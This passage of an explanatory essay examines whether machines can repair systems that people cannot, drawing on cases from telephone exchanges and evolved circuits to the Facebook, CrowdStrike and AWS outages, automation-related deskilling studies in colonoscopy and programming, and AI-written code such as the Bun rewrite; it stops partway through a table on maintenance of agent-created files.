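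Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *Microreboot* (2004), tested the limits of restarting as a way to repair software. They built an imitation of an online auction site and introduced 26 types of fault into it. A program called a recovery manager responded by restarting the smallest suspect component first. If the failures continued, it restarted larger and larger parts, up to the whole operating system, and if that didn't help, it called a human administrator.

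For 19 of the 26 fault types, either restarting small components was enough or no restart was needed. Individual components took about half a second to restart, compared with 19 seconds for the whole server process. In one comparison, an average of 78 user requests failed with each small restart and 3,917 with each full one. The recovery manager's diagnoses were crude and often wrong, but that mattered little because a needless small restart caused so little disruption.

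The seven remaining types needed larger restarts or other remedies, such as repairing the database. In four of the 19 successful cases, someone still had to correct the database by hand. In those four, the fault had replaced correct data with wrong but plausible data, such as another user's ID. To detect such errors, Candea and colleagues compared the site's answers with those of an identical copy without the injected fault. This comparison cannot reveal a design fault present from the start, because the copy has it too. A restart won't remove that kind of fault, so the recovery manager was set up to alert a person whenever it detected the same failure recurring.

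A restart will often clear a fault that depends on a rare coincidence, but bisection is poorly suited to finding it. Bisection is more promising for a fault that returns after every restart, because that fault is easy to reproduce. The worst case is a fault that has been there from the start, appears rarely and does lasting damage before anyone notices.

Recovery-oriented computing also provides the clearest argument for machine repair. In a later summary of the project, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, Fox notes that the US public telephone system achieved 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. He says no service can reach that level if people must take part in every operational decision. An operator who promises it therefore needs machines to restore service, however skilled the staff are. But those machines can be as crude as the recovery manager, and people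 can look for the cause the next day.

### Where people and machines differ

Computers do have one large advantage, which is speed. A person who considered one set of suspects per second would need about 35,000 years to check every set in a 40-part system, while a computer that tested a million per second would take 13 days. This is a good reason to use computers for the search, and perhaps a decisive one when the parts are too interdependent for shortcuts to work. But it doesn't justify accepting their answers unchecked, since anyone with a good test can check them.

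There is no general reason in principle why repair must be harder than building, and no theoretical point at which people can no longer repair a system but machines can. The strong form of the repair claim would require a system with no earlier good version, no trustworthy description of what it should do, and faults that nobody can reproduce. People would struggle to repair such a system. They would also have no way to tell whether a machine had repaired it, and it is hard to see how the machine could tell either.

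## Did earlier technologies pass the point where people could repair them?

In theory, there is no fixed limit on what people can repair, but real machines might still have reached one in practice. Several earlier technologies look as if they could have. Some tested themselves and replaced their own faulty parts, and one worked for reasons its designer could never fully explain.

### A telephone exchange and its dictionary

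An exchange is the equipment that connects one telephone line to another. In 1965 the Bell System, which then ran most US telephone services, began using the No. 1 Electronic Switching System, an exchange controlled by a computer program. *No. 1 ESS Maintenance Plan* (1964) explains that control was much more concentrated in this exchange than in earlier ones, so the equipment had to detect a fault almost instantly, before it affected many calls.

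Bell's engineers gave each exchange two copies of its central computer and had both carry out the same instructions in step. Circuits compared signals from the two copies every 5.5 millionths of a second. A mismatch showed that something was wrong but not which copy was at fault, so the exchange and its staff went through these steps:

1. The exchange paused its normal work and ran a short test to find the faulty copy.
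2. It took that copy out of service, and the other went on connecting calls. If the test had not succeeded within 40 milliseconds, a separate circuit tried different combinations of units until one worked.
3. The working copy put the faulty one through a long series of tests, with about 2,000 results, and printed a code that summarised them.
4. A technician looked up the code in a printed dictionary, which listed the circuit boards most likely to be faulty.
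5. The technician replaced the board and pressed a button. The exchange repeated the tests and, if they passed, turned off the warning lamp.

The engineers who compiled the dictionary thought it infeasible to work out by reasoning alone how every test would respond to every fault, so they deliberately introduced faults into the machine, one at a time, and recorded the results. They had already done this at a trial exchange in Morris, Illinois, where they introduced more than 50,000 known faults, according to Toy's *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (1978). The Morris dictionary ran to some 1,200 double-thickness pages but was incomplete. When engineers put faults into the Morris computer to test the dictionary, about 60% produced a result that matched an entry exactly. Technicians could trace another 16% with some awkward rules, but the dictionary did not cover the remaining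 quarter or so. The engineers designed the No. 1's dictionary so that a technician who found no exact match could look for the closest one.

A technician could therefore replace the right board without knowing how the computer worked. But according to a Bell Laboratories training text, the Morris exchange could diagnose most of its own troubles and still needed staff who were well trained in its basic principles. For faults that the No. 1's tests missed, its designers planned to let staff run a test program repeatedly on the spare computer while watching the signals with an oscilloscope.

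The exchange also depended on how quickly people replaced boards. Toy gives a formula for the average time before both copies are out of action at once:

average time to failure = μ / (2λ²)

Here λ is the rate at which one copy fails and μ is the repair rate, or one divided by the repair time. Suppose each copy fails once every 1,000 hours. If technicians take two hours to repair a failed copy, the pair fails about once every 250,000 hours, or 28 years. If they take 20 hours, the pair fails about once every 25,000 hours, or just under three years.

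The formula holds only if the exchange always detects a fault and switches over correctly, but often it did not. Toy attributes 20% of the downtime caused by the central computers to hardware faults, 15% to software errors, and about 30% to human error, as when a technician working on the faulty computer pulled a board out of the working one by mistake. The largest share, 35%, came from failures of automatic recovery, when the exchange did not detect a fault or could not put together a working set of units.

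For the No. 1 exchange, the answer to Forster's question about who mends the Mending Apparatus was Bell's engineers. Outages became rarer over the years as they corrected the programs and the technicians gained experience. The exchange shows that people already needed tools to diagnose a large machine in the 1960s, and that no one could have stepped in within 40 milliseconds. It does not show that they were unable to find a fault when they had a few hours and an oscilloscope.

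### Chips with spare rows

For the exchange's successor, the No. 1A, Bell's engineers also simulated faults on another computer, which let them develop tests before the hardware existed. Their program could handle circuits of up to 65,000 logic gates, the small units that combine 0s and 1s. The No. 1A's program memory had up to 20 blocks in use and two spares. When a block failed, the exchange loaded a copy of its contents from disk into a spare in less than a second.

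Chip makers now do both of these things on a much smaller scale. A memory chip typically goes through a sequence like this:

1. Designers describe what the circuit should do in a specialised language.
2. Software turns the description into gates, then chooses a position for each gate and a route for each wire.
3. Other software simulates the design, looks for mistakes and works out test inputs that would expose a gate stuck at 0 or 1.
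4. Once the factory has made the chip, a test circuit inside it writes known patterns into the memory, reads them back and notes which cells return the wrong value.
5. The chip, or the factory's test equipment, assigns spare rows or columns to cover the bad cells. From then on, any request for a faulty row goes to its spare.
6. The test runs again to check that the memory now works.

Choosing which rows and columns to replace can take some working out. Suppose a chip has one spare row and one spare column, and its bad cells are at row 2, column 5; row 2, column 9; and row 7, column 5. If the spare row replaces row 7, the two remaining bad cells are in different columns, and the spare column can't cover both. If the spare row replaces row 2, the spare column can replace column 5, and the chip works. A person could solve this example in a few seconds, but solving it for a chip with billions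 of cells requires a program.

No team could design, test or patch such a chip without software, so chips are strong evidence that people need tools, but weaker evidence that machines can repair what people can't. Switching in a spare row replaces part of the chip, and nobody has to learn why the original row failed. When a chip runs out of spares, the factory throws it away. Neither people nor more advanced machines can repair it, and the economics of chip making favour replacement for both.

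### IBM's complexity crisis

In October 2001 IBM published a manifesto about a "looming software complexity crisis". Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), developed the argument in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They predicted that computing systems would soon be too large and complex for even the most skilled specialists to install, configure and maintain. The only option they saw left was to build systems that manage themselves according to goals set by people. IBM called this autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort.

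Each part of such a system would have a manager program that went through four steps over and over again. For an online shop, they might look like this:

- **Monitor:** the manager collects measurements and finds that pages are taking six seconds to load.
- **Analyse:** it compares this with the goal of two seconds and works out that the database has too many requests.
- **Plan:** it decides to start a second copy of the database.
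- **Execute:** it starts the copy, sends half of the requests there and goes back to monitoring.

All four steps use a shared store of knowledge about the system, such as which parts depend on which others. The loop closely resembles the one Chin and colleagues consider necessary for control. An operator who installs a manager program hands over most of that loop but still sets the goals.

Kephart and Chess expected operators to hand over system management in stages. The software would first collect information for administrators, then suggest actions, and only later make the more routine decisions itself. They expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human errors, but warned that any mistake in the systems' goals would do much more damage and be very hard to trace. Wiener had similarly warned that people should be sure of a machine's purpose before switching it on.

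Their main example is less radical than the forecast because a person still makes the repair. An accounting system installs an upgrade made of five modules, and within minutes its tests detect wrong output from three of them. The system returns to the old version, analyzes its logs and the connections between modules, and identifies the module that caused the trouble. It then sends a report to a software developer, who debugs that module.

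Operators have since automated much of what IBM described. In large online services, software routinely restarts programs that stop responding, moves work away from broken machines and adds capacity when demand rises. It can also withdraw a new release that causes errors. Most of these actions are restarts, replacements or rollbacks, and engineers still did most of the work of finding root causes well after 2003. Mace's advice in 2020 to stop the harm first and investigate later was for the people who would investigate. AI models have begun to take on some of that work, and automatic recovery in cloud services has its own failures.

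So IBM was right that people could not run such systems by hand. The stronger part of the forecast, that the systems would defeat even the most skilled specialists, is hard to judge because someone who believes it can reply that specialists coped only because the automation arrived in time. That may be true, but it would make the forecast almost impossible to refute. Loose use of the term "autonomic computing" also made the forecast hard to judge. *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005), a set of slides from IBM Research, lists descriptions of autonomic computing found on the web, including "not a product", "shipping now" and "years off".

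IBM also mixed the argument that skilled people were scarce with the argument that systems had exceeded what skilled people could do. Ganek and Corbi (2003), writing in IBM's own journal, observed that complex systems needed more and more skilled people to install and maintain them. A shortage of skilled people is a good reason to automate, but it is a problem of numbers and wages, and it does not support the second argument. IBM sold computers and services, so it had an obvious interest in presenting automation as the only choice.

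Mark Burgess, who taught at Oslo College, took a different approach to self-repair when he wrote Cfengine. An administrator gives the program a description of how each computer should be set up, and Cfengine regularly compares the computer with the description and corrects any difference. If someone has changed a file's permissions, for example, it changes them back without finding out who did it or why. Cfengine does almost no diagnosis, but people can read the description and check the result against it.

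In *Needles in the Craystack*, Burgess (2001) considered computers almost trivial next to living things, though still too complex for people to grasp in every detail. He worried less about this complexity than about people taking technology for granted and fewer students wanting to learn how it worked. He divided people into users and menders, and thought it dangerous for a society to depend on a few experts, however well they meant. In his account, people are giving up the skill of repair but could choose to keep it.

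### A circuit that nobody designed

The best evidence of a machine that people could not fully explain comes from a very small electronic circuit. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced it in the mid-1990s with a program that imitated natural selection. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit can be changed by loading a new file of settings. The program loaded candidate circuits one at a time into a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, played tones of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and scored how well each circuit told them apart. It kept the better circuits, made small random changes to them and tried again.

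The resulting circuit was nearly perfect at the task. It used only 100 of the 24,000 logic gates available, according to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021). Some of its cells had no connection to the rest, yet the output became less reliable when Thompson held them at a constant value. The circuit also worked less well on another chip of the same model. In *Creatures from Primordial Silicon*, the journalist Clive Davidson called a similar Thompson circuit, which distinguished the words "go" and "stop", a machine "that nobody understands".

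Thompson and a colleague later worked out most of how the tone circuit functioned. They first drew it as an ordinary logic diagram, which showed that the circuit's feedback loops shut down within 20 billionths of a second whenever the input went high. Nothing they could measure then changed until the input dropped again. Yet within 200 billionths of a second of the drop, the circuit settled on an output that depended on how long the input had been high. The circuit had somehow kept a trace of the pulse's length while it appeared inactive.

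They looked for hidden activity by measuring the chip's power consumption, bringing internal signals out where they could observe them, and building a detector for extremely short pulses. They also simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked, which suggested that the original relied on some physical property of its own chip. They found a better clue in the circuit's ancestors. The first ancestor to respond to frequency at all had oscillated after each pulse, at one of two speeds depending on the pulse's length.

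With this clue, Thompson and his colleague could explain how most of the final circuit worked. One part starts to oscillate slightly differently after a long pulse than after a short one, and the other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The apparently unconnected cells lie on or beside the path of the signals between these parts and affect the signals' timing. They could not explain how the pulse length changed the oscillation. Their best guess was that an unintended store of electric charge somewhere in the chip slowly filled or drained during the pulse.

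They could still answer the question that would matter most to an engineer: might the circuit suddenly misbehave after months of working well? They judged this very unlikely, because every high input resets the whole circuit. In Rosenberg's terms, they understood the circuit for a particular purpose without having a complete explanation of it.

Thompson's circuit partly supports the premise that a machine can become too hard for people to diagnose. Competent people with good tools looked for a cause and did not find it. But the team was tiny, and the obstacle was an obscure physical effect in about 100 cells rather than great complexity. The case gives no evidence that another machine could do the diagnosing. The program that evolved the circuit judged each candidate only by its output and produced no explanation. Earlier circuits from its run did contain a clue, but people had to find them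 and work out what they meant. If the circuit failed on a new chip, the program could perhaps evolve a replacement there, but that would not repair the original.

Later research stalled for a different reason. According to Whitley and colleagues, Xilinx discontinued Thompson's line of chips, which was unusual because the format of its settings files was published. Manufacturers moved to encrypted files for reasons of cost and security, and experiments like his stopped. They resumed only after outsiders worked out the format of another company's chip. During the halt, researchers had the ability to do the work but lacked the documentation. Whitley and colleagues then loaded the same simple, hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of one model. It ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles per second, a spread of about 6%. Such differences could explain why Thompson's circuit did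 not transfer well.

### An old spacecraft and a lost recipe

Weizenbaum thought large programs became "immune to change" once their authors had left. The repair of Voyager 1 is a good test of this, because engineers had to rearrange the software of a 46-year-old spacecraft without breaking it.

The engineers had very few chances to experiment. By NASA's dates, 158 days passed between the fault and the first repaired data. With a 45-hour wait for each reply, they could have sent a command and seen its result at most about 84 times. According to Astronomy Now's *NASA's Voyager 1 probe calls home after five months*, they first relocated only the code that packages data about the spacecraft's own condition. This let them confirm that the method worked before they relied on it for the scientific data.

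The engineers also did not have to act within minutes, as many operators do, because Voyager 1 was still receiving commands and otherwise working normally. Its 1970s computer is also small by modern standards. The repair is strong evidence that age and the loss of the original authors do not put a system beyond repair, as long as people know what its memory should contain, but it is much weaker evidence about systems a million times larger.

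The United States forgot how to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, used in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by US and British submarines. The agency responsible discovered this when the country set out to refurbish the warheads. In a report quoted by Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed poor records from the 1980s and the departure of almost everyone with production experience. Specialists searched the old records and eventually worked out the process again. Edwards (2009), in *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles*, put the delay at a year or more and the cost at $69 million.

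Fogbank proves that a society can forget how its own machines work, but it is a manufactured material whose complexity never grew beyond human understanding. The US nuclear weapons agency lost the skill to make it by keeping bad records and letting experts go. It recovered the skill by paying people to work on the problem, without needing a more advanced system to solve it for them.

Recovering the process evidently took more than finding the right document. *Curating the Stockpile*, a note by Nukewatch, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, points to an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory about the recovery and sums up its technical lesson as "It's the impurity, stupid!" If a material depends on an impurity, its makers may have produced it correctly for years without knowing that the impurity mattered, and so without recording it. Good records would not have fully protected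 the agency against that kind of loss.

Nukewatch also recalls that people used the loss of Fogbank to argue against refurbishing old warheads and for designing new ones. The group has its own reasons to oppose new warheads, so it may understate the difficulty when it says the agency only needed to give production "some emphasis". Still, its complaint applies well beyond weapons, because the people who declare a system beyond repair often want to replace it. In this case, the knowledge was recovered once someone paid for the search.

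## When automatic repair fails, can people still take over?

The agency that had lost the recipe for Fogbank could spend a year or more recovering it, but an online service loses customers every minute it is down. Large outages show most clearly how well engineers manage when automatic recovery fails, and three companies have published detailed accounts of theirs.

### A network that locked out its own engineers

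A private network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres. During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity took down every connection in it. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a bug in its tool for blocking dangerous commands had let this one through.

A second automatic system then made matters worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a server. When a site loses contact with the data centres, its software treats the site's own connection as faulty and stops advertising its location to the rest of the internet. This is sensible if only one site loses contact and the others can answer instead. This time every site lost contact at once, so they all stopped advertising their locations, and nobody could find the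 DNS servers even though they were still running.

Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and their separate emergency network was also down. Many of the tools they used to investigate outages had stopped working because they depended on DNS. According to @Scale (2023), the website of an engineering conference run by Facebook's parent company, Meta, the engineers could not get into any internal system, including the monitoring systems, and the outage lasted more than six hours.

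Facebook eventually sent engineers to the data centers. This took time because physical security there is strict and the routers are hard to modify even in person. The engineers could not confirm what had gone wrong or restore the backbone until they were inside.

Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restarting everything at once could have damaged electrical equipment, so the engineers increased the load gradually. They had practised this in "storm" drills, in which Facebook deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone, but the drills still helped, and the services came back without another large failure.

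People could understand the original fault, which was one bad command, but for most of those six hours the engineers had no way to inspect the system or change it.

### Eight million computers and one missing value

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. The company regularly sends the program small data files that list the patterns it should look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a file that made Windows crash.

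CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The definition of one type of pattern listed 21 pieces of information, but the code that collected them supplied only 20. This did no harm for almost five months, because every test and earlier file accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never read it. The July file required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, and because part of Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows.

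CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved this file. The checker worked from the same definition as the tool staff used to write the files, so it also expected 21 values. This is a simple case of correlated errors. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists "trust in the checks" and the success of earlier files among the reasons for releasing this one. The company also sent the file to customers without first trying it on a small group.

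CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that connected later. By then, the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A computer that crashes whenever it starts may never run long enough to fetch a corrected file, so technicians had to repair many of the affected computers by hand.

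That took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives the number of Windows computers running Falcon that were online as a percentage of the number online before the faulty update. It passed 97% by 24 July, nearly six days after the release, and reached about 99% by 29 July, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed computers that were working again.

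CrowdStrike diagnosed the fault quickly, identifying the file to withdraw within 78 minutes and publishing an outline of the cause five days later. The repair was slow because so many machines needed it, but a technician at an airport or a hospital could do it without understanding the cause.

### An address that deleted itself

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Many of its own services depend on DynamoDB, a database so large that AWS uses software to maintain its hundreds of thousands of DNS records. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a plan of which equipment each address should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so that the service can survive losing any one copy.

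Late on 19 October 2025, two Enactors got in each other's way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then ran into unusually long delays as it applied the plan.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by this time.
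4. The second Enactor began its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans. One of them was the plan that the first Enactor had just put into force.

This left the address pointing to nothing. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so the software could not repair the damage it had caused.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. The engineers did not need the whole explanation to restore service. The failures began at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time. By 12.38 a.m. the engineers had traced them to the DNS records, and by 2.25 a.m. they had restored the records. Customers could use DynamoDB again by 2.40 a.m., just under three hours after the failures began.

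The outage then spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Its management software holds a temporary lease on each physical server and has to keep renewing it. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When the software tried to renew them all, the work took so long that leases expired again before it finished, which added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4.14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines. The restarts cleared the queues, and all the leases were back by 5.28 a.m.

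A backlog of network settings then caused automatic health checks to fail on healthy equipment, and the software kept removing that equipment from service and putting it back. At 9.36 a.m. the engineers turned off part of this automation, which returned the healthy equipment to use. Most services were normal by 2.20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after the first failures, although some customers' data warehouses stayed unavailable until the early hours of the next day. AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

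### What the engineers needed

In all three outages, people made the repairs that automation could not, and they could explain the cause afterwards. This is evidence against the premise that systems outgrow people's ability to diagnose them, because these are among the largest computer systems in existence. But the evidence is limited, because companies publish accounts of failures too big to hide and have an interest in presenting them as understood and fixed. An outage that software fixed in ten seconds would not get a report, and a small fault that nobody ever explained might not either.

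The accounts are more useful for showing what people need in order to make repairs. Facebook's engineers had too little access, and their careful restart depended on practice. CrowdStrike's customers needed enough people who could get to the machines. At AWS, a written procedure for the lease problem might have saved some of the time between 2.25 a.m., when DynamoDB's records were back, and 4.14 a.m., when the engineers began the restarts that worked.

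*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes another incident at Meta that combined several of these problems. A scheduler, which starts and stops other programs in a data centre, received a faulty update and began stopping programs that should have kept running. One of them was a data store that the scheduler itself needed, so the scheduler failed too. The engineers could not withdraw the update in the normal way because that required a working scheduler. They were nearly in the same position as the people in Forster's story when the Mending Apparatus breaks, but they recovered because they had built and tested separate tools for starting programs without the scheduler. They had also introduced the update in stages, so it affected only one data centre, and they could send users' traffic elsewhere while they worked.

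Lopreiato and colleagues add that engineers rarely use these recovery tools because major outages are so uncommon, and that this can make them less confident and more prone to mistakes when they have to use the tools under stress. Meta now makes its teams practise. Staff who run a more reliable system get less experience of failure, a problem a psychologist described in industrial plants more than forty years ago.

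### Bainbridge's ironies

In her paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the operator, the person at a plant's controls, as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them. She saw two ironies in this. Designers make mistakes too, which can be a major source of trouble, and they still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Inner Airmanship (2018), a website about flying, quotes her conclusion that the operator may be left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them.

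Bainbridge (1983) argues that a person taking over needs manual control skills to stabilise the process and cognitive skills to diagnose the fault. She illustrates the manual skills with studies of workers who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced workers made as few adjustments as possible, and the output moved quickly and smoothly to its target. Inexperienced workers overcorrected, and the output swung back and forth. She writes that physical skills of this sort deteriorate when people do not use them.

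Suppose ten engineers deal with 200 faults a year, or 20 each. Their employer then installs software that handles the 190 easiest, leaving the ten hardest, or one per engineer. The software works as intended, but it makes the engineers' job harder and less familiar.

The three outages fit Bainbridge's first irony closely. Designers' mistakes in Facebook's checking tool, CrowdStrike's file checker and AWS's Enactors helped cause the outages, though all three existed to prevent or correct errors. The second irony fits less well. AWS's engineers were left with a problem that nobody had planned for, but the technicians who restored crashed computers had tedious rather than difficult work, so the tasks left to people are better described as "arbitrary" than as "hardest".

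None of the outages shows that engineers had lost skill. They restored service, and the delays had other obvious causes. To find out whether automation erodes engineers' skills, researchers have to measure what they can do when it is off.

### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. Automation could cause either. An operator needs to know which problem it has, because a former expert may need only a refresher, while someone who never learned needs to be taught from the start.

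The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

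*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The AI switched on automatically on randomly scheduled days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the equipment.

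| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

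The comparison resembles the test of dependence suggested earlier, in which an operator removes a repair system and measures what happens. It also indicates that the test can overstate a system's benefit if there is no baseline from before the system was introduced. Detection with AI was lower than in the doctors' earlier record, although the difference was not statistically significant. Data from only the period after AI arrived would show AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors who worked without it had already got used to having it.

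The patients in the second period may instead have had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain why the table shows detection falling both with and without AI. They were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no group of similar doctors who never received AI to show whether detection was falling anyway.

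The fall also varied widely between centres. The rate dropped by 12.1 percentage points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, but changed much less at the two centres that started lowest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The study covered only one AI product, and several doctors did few examinations.

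Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such a system become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who looks less carefully on days without AI might return to normal as soon as the AI is gone for good, while one who can no longer recognise a flat, pale growth would need training. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which might have helped distinguish less careful looking from lost skill.

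So the finding is a good reason to investigate further but a weak basis for predictions about other professions. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, has told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. The study also concerns a routine task, spotting adenomas, which corresponds to noticing a fault, the first step in the control loop. An operator who misses faults has a serious problem, but the doctors did not have to work out why a complicated system had failed, so the study has little to do with diagnosis in the sense used here.

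### Programmers who skipped the errors

The main experiment on learning a skill comes closer to testing diagnosis. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions on request. The other half had the same instructions and could search the web, but without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

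It was hard to keep the second group from using AI. In an early trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. For the main experiment, the researchers switched to a different recruitment platform and checked recordings of the participants' screens.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 points. If AI had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been chance.

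The quiz tested concepts, code reading, and debugging, which meant identifying and explaining errors. The gap was widest for debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the participants without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them by themselves. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. This is close to Bainbridge's argument, except that here the AI removed the practice before the skill had formed. However, the researchers had not planned the comparison between question types, so it is more tentative than the overall result.

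How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who repeatedly asked it to find or check their errors took 31 minutes on average and scored 24%. Seven others, who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, averaged 22 minutes and 65%. But participants chose their own approach, and some may have asked for more help with errors because they were already struggling. The groups are also tiny, and the one with the highest average score, 86%, had two people. The results are therefore weak evidence that programmers should use AI as a tutor and do the repairs themselves.

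Within days, Sean Goedecke complained in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes them slower and dumber. He was right to object to "slower", since the AI group was, if anything, slightly faster. "Dumber" also goes too far. The experiment measured what people had learned about one unfamiliar tool, Trio, in about half an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards. Nobody retested the participants a month later, when the difference might have grown or disappeared. They also had less reason to learn Trio than a programmer who needed it for work.

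The experiment is also weaker evidence about beginners than many summaries imply. More than half of each group had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior" and The Next Web repeats the description under a headline about juniors who never learn to debug. The experiment found that experienced programmers learned less about a new tool when AI helped them. It did not test whether someone who starts a career with AI will ever learn to debug, which would take years to find out.

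A quiz without AI is the right test for an emergency in which the AI is unavailable or has already tried and failed. Programmers at work usually have their AI assistant, but the people at Facebook in 2021 would also have expected to have their usual tools, and they lost them to the same fault they needed the tools to find.

The engineers who took on that emergency also learned their trade before AI coding assistants came into wide use in late 2022. Many of those who handled the later outages probably did too. Their success is good evidence that skilled people can still take over from failed automation, but we can infer little from it about whether programmers trained with AI will be able to do the same.

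## Who repairs software now, people or AI systems?

Programmers who train with AI will also maintain different programs, because AI models now write much of the new code. That makes software a good place to test both parts of the claim that machines can repair some systems that people cannot.

### How much code AI models write

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company accepted into its own codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic sells that agent and produced the figure itself. The figure also doesn't measure who finds the faults in the code.

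One project gives a better idea of the pace. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He did much of this with a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5, and he discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel, and they rewrote 535,496 lines of code in about two days. Each commit, or saved set of changes, went through two reviews that looked for faults. Even so, none of the resulting code compiled, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in around 12 hours.

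This is machine repair on a large scale, but of an easy kind. A compiler error comes with a message that points to a line of code, and running the compiler again shows whether the fix worked. Sumner also had the old version of Bun as a reference for the new one, and Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he had a test suite with a million assertions, or individual checks. A port from one language to another starts with the correct description that de Kleer and Williams's method needs, which many programs lack.

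People were still involved in the work. For most of the 11 days that the port took, Sumner read the agents' output for signs of trouble and had Claude change the process that was producing the code. He could hardly have read all the code in that time, because the change added more than a million lines, which would take about 35 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

### Who changes the code afterwards

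In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied who changes programs once they are in use. They chose 508 files created by AI agents from 100 popular public code repositories, and 508 files created by people in the same projects over the same period. They followed each file for at least six months.

| | Files created by agents | Files created by people |
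|---|---|---|
| Later commits | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Share of those commits that people made | 83.21% | 92.98% |
| Commits that added features | 336 | 256 |
| Commits that fixed bugs | 181 | 284 |

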